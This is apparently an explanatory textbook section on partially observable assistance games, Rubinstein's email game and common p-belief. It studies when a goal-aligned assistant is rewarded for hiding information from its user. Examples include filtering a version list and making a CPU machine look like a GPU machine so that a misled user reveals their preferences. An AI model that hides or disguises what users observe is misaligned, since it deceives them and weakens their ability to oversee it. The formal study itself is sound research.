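In the assistance games so far, the person could see everything the assistant saw, but real assistants often see things the person doesn't. A coding assistant, for example, reads files and tool outputs that its user never opens. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study games where the assistant can also have private information. They extend the earlier definition with a set of possible observations for each player and a rule that gives the probability of each pair of observations after the players act. The players might not see the state of the world or each other's actions.

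### What the coordinator has to track

The theorem of Nayyar and colleagues still applies, because it allows every player to have private observations and a private memory. But the coordinator's hidden state now includes the state of the world and everything each player has privately observed, as well as θ. The assistant now needs a full prescription, with an action for each thing it might privately know. If it has seen one of 1,024 possible files and has 1,024 actions, the number of possible prescriptions for a single step has more than 3,000 digits. If the assistant had no private information, the coordinator would only have to choose one of the 1,024 actions for it.

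The assistant's belief about θ is no longer public either. In the kitchen, a helper who saw the person start with bread gave the sandwich a probability of 8/11, or 0.73. Suppose the helper has also noticed a bowl on the table, which is twice as likely to be there if the person wants soup than if they want a sandwich. The helper's probability for the sandwich then falls to 4/7, or 0.57. A person who doesn't know whether the helper noticed the bowl can't tell which of the two probabilities it holds.

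This undermines two results from earlier sections. The optimal human policy of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the assistant's belief, which the person can no longer compute. The modified Bellman update relied on the person knowing how the assistant would respond to each action, and that response now depends on what the assistant has seen. Finding the best pair of policies is also NEXP-hard, because the game is an ordinary two-player Dec-POMDP when θ has only one possible value. Emmons and colleagues point out that if the players share all their private information, the problem becomes a POMDP again, which is probably much easier to solve.

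### Hiding some facts to reveal others

Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that shares the person's goal would ever keep information from them. They call one signal at least as informative as another if someone could produce the second from the first, possibly using random numbers, without knowing the state. An assistant's action is observation-interfering if some other action would change the world in the same way and give the same immediate reward, but would give the person a strictly more informative signal whatever the person did.

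In Emmons and colleagues' first example, the assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which scores 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would score −0.5 on average, so the user does nothing and scores 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the user runs the experiment only after a successful installation and scores 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where earlier work had found an incentive to hide error messages.

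They prove that if the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies never uses an interfering action. This is because a person who receives the fuller signal can always ignore the extra part and act as before.

The result changes when the assistant knows something the user doesn't. In another example, there are ten versions of CUDA, and a user asks for a list of the available ones. Only some of these are compatible with the other software on the machine, and only the assistant knows which. The assistant can do nothing except remove versions from the list. The user then installs a version and scores 1 if it is available and compatible. If the assistant leaves the list alone, the user has to guess, and succeeds about 53 per cent of the time under the probabilities Emmons and colleagues specify. If the assistant removes every incompatible version, any choice from the list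 works. All optimal pairs in this game require interfering actions.

This seems to contradict a standard theorem that more information can't hurt a single decision-maker. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by defining interference for whole policies. If the user doesn't know why versions are missing, the shortened list contains less information than the full one. But if the user knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can also infer from the shortened list which versions will work. The full list doesn't contain that information, so the user couldn't have produced the shortened list from it.

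They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies without policy-level interference. Among the assistant's optimal policies for each step, they choose one that leaves the person with the least uncertainty about the state. If a more informative policy had the same effects on the world, the person could ignore the extra information, so that policy would also be optimal. But it would leave the person with less uncertainty than the chosen policy, which contradicts the choice.

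The theorem doesn't guarantee that the person will understand the more informative policy. Suppose a display shows a random number from −20 to 0 when it is cold outside and from 0 to 40 when it is warm. An assistant with better information could replace the number with its own estimate in degrees, or with a code in which high numbers mean cold. Both can be equally informative to someone who knows the policy, but a person who takes the display at face value would misread the code.

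### Knowing what the assistant's policy is

Emmons and colleagues prove that even when the assistant interferes, a person who knows the game and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs, so that things they consider 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. The person treats the assistant as part of the environment and applies Bayes' rule to everything the assistant might have seen and done. If the assistant changes its policy between games, the person also needs to know how the policy changes. A calibrated prior over the assistant's possible policies is enough.

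An example with a list of two versions shows how the beliefs differ. Each version is available with probability 1/2 and compatible with probability 1/2, and at least one is both available and compatible. Suppose the user sees only version 1.

| What the user assumes | Probability that version 2 is available |
|---|---|
| The list is complete | 0 |
| The assistant removes incompatible versions | 1/3 |
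| Half of all assistants do this and half show everything | 1/5 |

If the assistant does filter the list, version 2 is missing because it is available but incompatible, compatible but unavailable, or neither available nor compatible. These cases are equally likely, so the correct probability that version 2 is available is 1/3. Someone who takes the list at face value still installs version 1, which works, so their false belief does no harm in this game. It could do harm later if they tell a colleague with a different machine that version 2 isn't available.

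Knowing the policy is enough for the user to be calibrated, but some signals also depend on what the assistant expects the user to know. An assistant that filters the list doesn't need to know whether the user understands the filter, because the best choice is the same either way. To use the reversed temperature code, however, the assistant has to expect the user to know it. If the user's response to the displayed number also depends on what the assistant will expect, the user needs to know that the assistant expects them to know the code. The public belief methods in earlier sections avoid these chains of expectations by assuming that the policies are common knowledge.

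### People who choose by immediate reward or make mistakes

An assistant can also have reasons to interfere when it knows nothing that the person doesn't. This can happen when people choose by immediate reward and won't give up any of it to inform the assistant, much like the literal humans in earlier sections. Emmons and colleagues describe a user who chooses between two computers for a job. The user cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the brand of CPU. Later, the assistant chooses between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for the user. The right choice earns a reward of 1 when the user makes it and 10 when the assistant does.

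If the user is choosing between two CPU machines, the assistant learns only which brand they prefer. It can make one look like a GPU machine to learn whether the user prefers CPUs or GPUs, which matters more. Suppose all preferences are equally likely and there is no discounting. Without interference, the pair earns 1 from the user's choice and an average of 5 from the assistant's guess. If the assistant interferes, the pair earns an average of only 0.5 from the user's choice, because the user can't see the brands, but 10 from the assistant's choice.

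This interferes at the level of policies as well as actions, and if users trust the display, they are wrong about what they are choosing. If the four pairs of computers in the example are equally likely, a user who knows the policy assigns only a 50% probability to the displayed GPU machine being real.

The same reward is possible without interference. The user could choose the first computer to signal GPU and the second to signal CPU, regardless of brand. But the user and assistant would have to agree on this code, and the user would have to ignore their preference between the computers on offer. A message from the assistant doesn't remove the incentive to interfere, because the user has the missing information.

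The other reason applies to Boltzmann-rational people, who make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which shows only which setting is better. With the summary, the user expects the better setting to be worth 4.

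| What the user reads | Gap between the settings | Chance of choosing the worse one, at β = 1 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 or 7, equally often | 27% or 0.1% | 3.862 |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.928 |

The summary is better because it prevents many mistakes when the gap is small and adds few when the gap is large. Its advantage is less than 2 per cent and depends on β. When β is below about 0.77, the manual is better, because a user who chooses almost at random gains most from seeing a gap of 7. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any positive β, some game without private information gives the assistant this incentive.

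They explain the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual. But the calculation doesn't include the document's length, so it would be the same for a one-line message that gave both values. The example shows that a Boltzmann user can do worse with more information, but it isn't evidence about how people read manuals.

### What a communication channel changes

If the assistant can send messages to the person without reducing the reward, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant avoids interfering actions and the person takes observations at face value. In the CUDA example, the assistant would leave the list intact and say which versions are compatible. If the person can send messages too, they can also choose actions by immediate reward, because they can state their preferences directly. The channel must have enough capacity to convey anything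 the sender might have seen. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to remain relevant in practice, because reading messages takes time, and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

They also simulated a game without messages, in which hiding information has a downside. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The user sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the user chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann rule. The assistant's best policy is to hide the products with the lowest second quality, counting any value it can't see as 0.5.

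Emmons and colleagues ran 30,000 trials for each setting. The rule gives exact averages for the two extreme kinds of user, one who always picks the best visible product and one who picks at random.

| Products hidden | Best pick, assistant sees 0 | Best pick, assistant sees 2 | Best pick, assistant sees 5 | Random pick, assistant sees 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.05 |
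| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.21 |

An assistant with no private information should hide no products. With a careful user, an assistant that sees two products should hide one, and an assistant that sees all five should hide two or three. If the user chooses at random, the assistant that sees all five should hide four, in effect making the choice itself. The simulations, which involved no human participants, followed the same pattern. An assistant that could vary the number of hidden products might do better.

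### Seventeen messages and no agreement

The theorems about channels assume that every message arrives. Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) shows what can happen when messages can get lost. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Common Knowledge*, Lizzi and Joanna want to have dinner where their favourite chef is working. He is at restaurant A with probability 0.51 and at B with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi knows which. The table gives Lizzi's payoff first, then Joanna's.

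| | Chef at A | Chef at B |
|---|---|---|
| Both go to A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Both go to B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Only Lizzi goes to B | −4, 0 | −4, 0 |
| Only Joanna goes to B | 0, −4 | 0, −4 |

If the chef is at B, Lizzi's computer sends Joanna a message. Each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until one fails to arrive. Suppose each message fails with probability 0.01.

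Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Rubinstein’s Proof*, show by induction that both always go to A:

1. If Joanna receives nothing, the chef is at A with probability 0.51/(0.51 + 0.0049), or about 99 per cent. Lizzi then goes to A, so Joanna should too.
2. If Lizzi has sent the first message but received no confirmation, either her message or Joanna's reply failed. The chance that hers failed is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01), or 50.25 per cent. In that case Joanna goes to A. Going to B is therefore worth at most −4 × 0.5025 + 2 × 0.4975 = −1.02 to Lizzi, and going to A is worth 0.
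3. If Joanna has received the first message but no reply to her confirmation, she faces the same odds about whether Lizzi received it, and so on for every later message.

When the chef is at B, at least 17 messages arrive 84 per cent of the time. Each player then knows that the other knows where the chef is, and so on for many levels, but they still go to A. They average 1.02, the same as they would without messages. If the chef's location were common knowledge, they could average 2.

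Rubinstein observed that this goes against intuition, since people would probably go to B after 17 messages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Binmore and Samuelson found that long exchanges don't occur, or that players ignore them, if sending or reading messages lowers the players' payoffs. Lederman blames the assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's rationality. If one player thinks the other is likely enough to go to B irrationally, they can coordinate after a few messages.

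### The same game with a shared reward

Lizzi and Joanna don't have the same payoffs, so they aren't playing an assistance game. If they go to different restaurants, only the one at B loses 4. Suppose they both lose 4 in that case, and that Joanna goes to B whenever she receives at least one message. If Lizzi has sent a message and received no confirmation, her choices are worth:

| | Go to A | Go to B |
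|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 0 | −1.02 |
| Shared payoffs | −1.99 | −1.02 |

With the shared payoff, she should go to B, because staying at A no longer protects her from the loss if Joanna received the message. The pair averages 1.97, only 0.03 less than with perfect communication.

Morris and Shin make the same point in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996), using two generals who have to attack together. The failure occurs only if the players have different objectives and can't commit to their policies before the messages are sent. Shared rewards remove the first condition. A designer can also commit an assistant to a policy by programming it, but can't do the same for the person.

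Whatever the payoffs are, if any message can fail and nobody may go to B when the chef is at A, then any policy that sometimes sends both players to B also risks sending them to different restaurants. A team that maximises its average reward can accept a small risk of splitting up. If messages fail 1 per cent of the time, the risk is worth taking unless the penalty for a split exceeds 198.

### Being close enough to common knowledge

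The number of confirmations is a poor measure of how close players are to common knowledge. The standard alternative is common p-belief, which Monderer and Samet (1989) developed in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. If p is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

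With automatic confirmations, it is never common p-belief that the chef is at B for any p of 1/2 or more, because whoever sent the last message thinks the probability that it arrived is less than 1/2. But if Lizzi sends a single message and nobody confirms it, the chef's location becomes common 0.99-belief as soon as the message arrives. Lizzi is 99 per cent sure that Joanna has it, and Joanna is certain of everything relevant. They can then coordinate on B even with the original payoffs, because Lizzi's expected payoff from going there is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94.

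How large p has to be depends on the payoffs. With the original ones, going to B is worthwhile if the other player goes there with probability at least 2/3. With shared payoffs, the threshold is 0.4, which is low enough for the automatic confirmations to meet. Morris and Shin report a general result for thresholds below 1/2. If a fact is true with probability $1-\delta$ and the players start from the same prior, it is common p-belief with probability at least

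$$1-\delta\,\frac{1-p}{1-2p}.$$

This holds for any system of messages. If the chef were at A only 5 per cent of the time, it would be common 0.4-belief at least 85 per cent of the time that he is at B. The formula guarantees nothing for the original odds, although the players can still coordinate.

More generally, suppose a finite game has a strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by deviating alone, when its payoffs are common knowledge. Morris and Shin explain that it remains an equilibrium when the payoffs are common p-belief, for some p below 1. But they also show that when players choose from a continuum of actions, there may be no p below 1 that is high enough. For example, two friends choose where to meet on a street that runs from a bar at 0 to a restaurant at 1. They want to be close together, and each also benefits if the other is nearer the bar in dry weather and nearer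 the restaurant in wet weather. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

Each friend does best to stand at the average of the places where the other might be, weighted by probability. This averaging brings the places for dry and wet weather closer together until they coincide, so in every equilibrium the friends ignore the weather. If dry and wet weather are equally likely, they earn 0 on average.

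This failure also depends on the payoffs. Each friend benefits from the other's position but not from their own. If both instead receive the average of the two payoffs, they can go to the bar or the restaurant based on what each knows about the weather. They then earn 0.485, and neither gains by changing their policy while the other's stays the same.

A shared reward doesn't guarantee that the players will find the better equilibrium. In the restaurant game with shared payoffs, always going to A is still an equilibrium, because if either player goes to B alone, both lose 4. Similarly, a person and an assistant who each expect the other to ignore their messages can stay in a worse equilibrium even if every message arrives.
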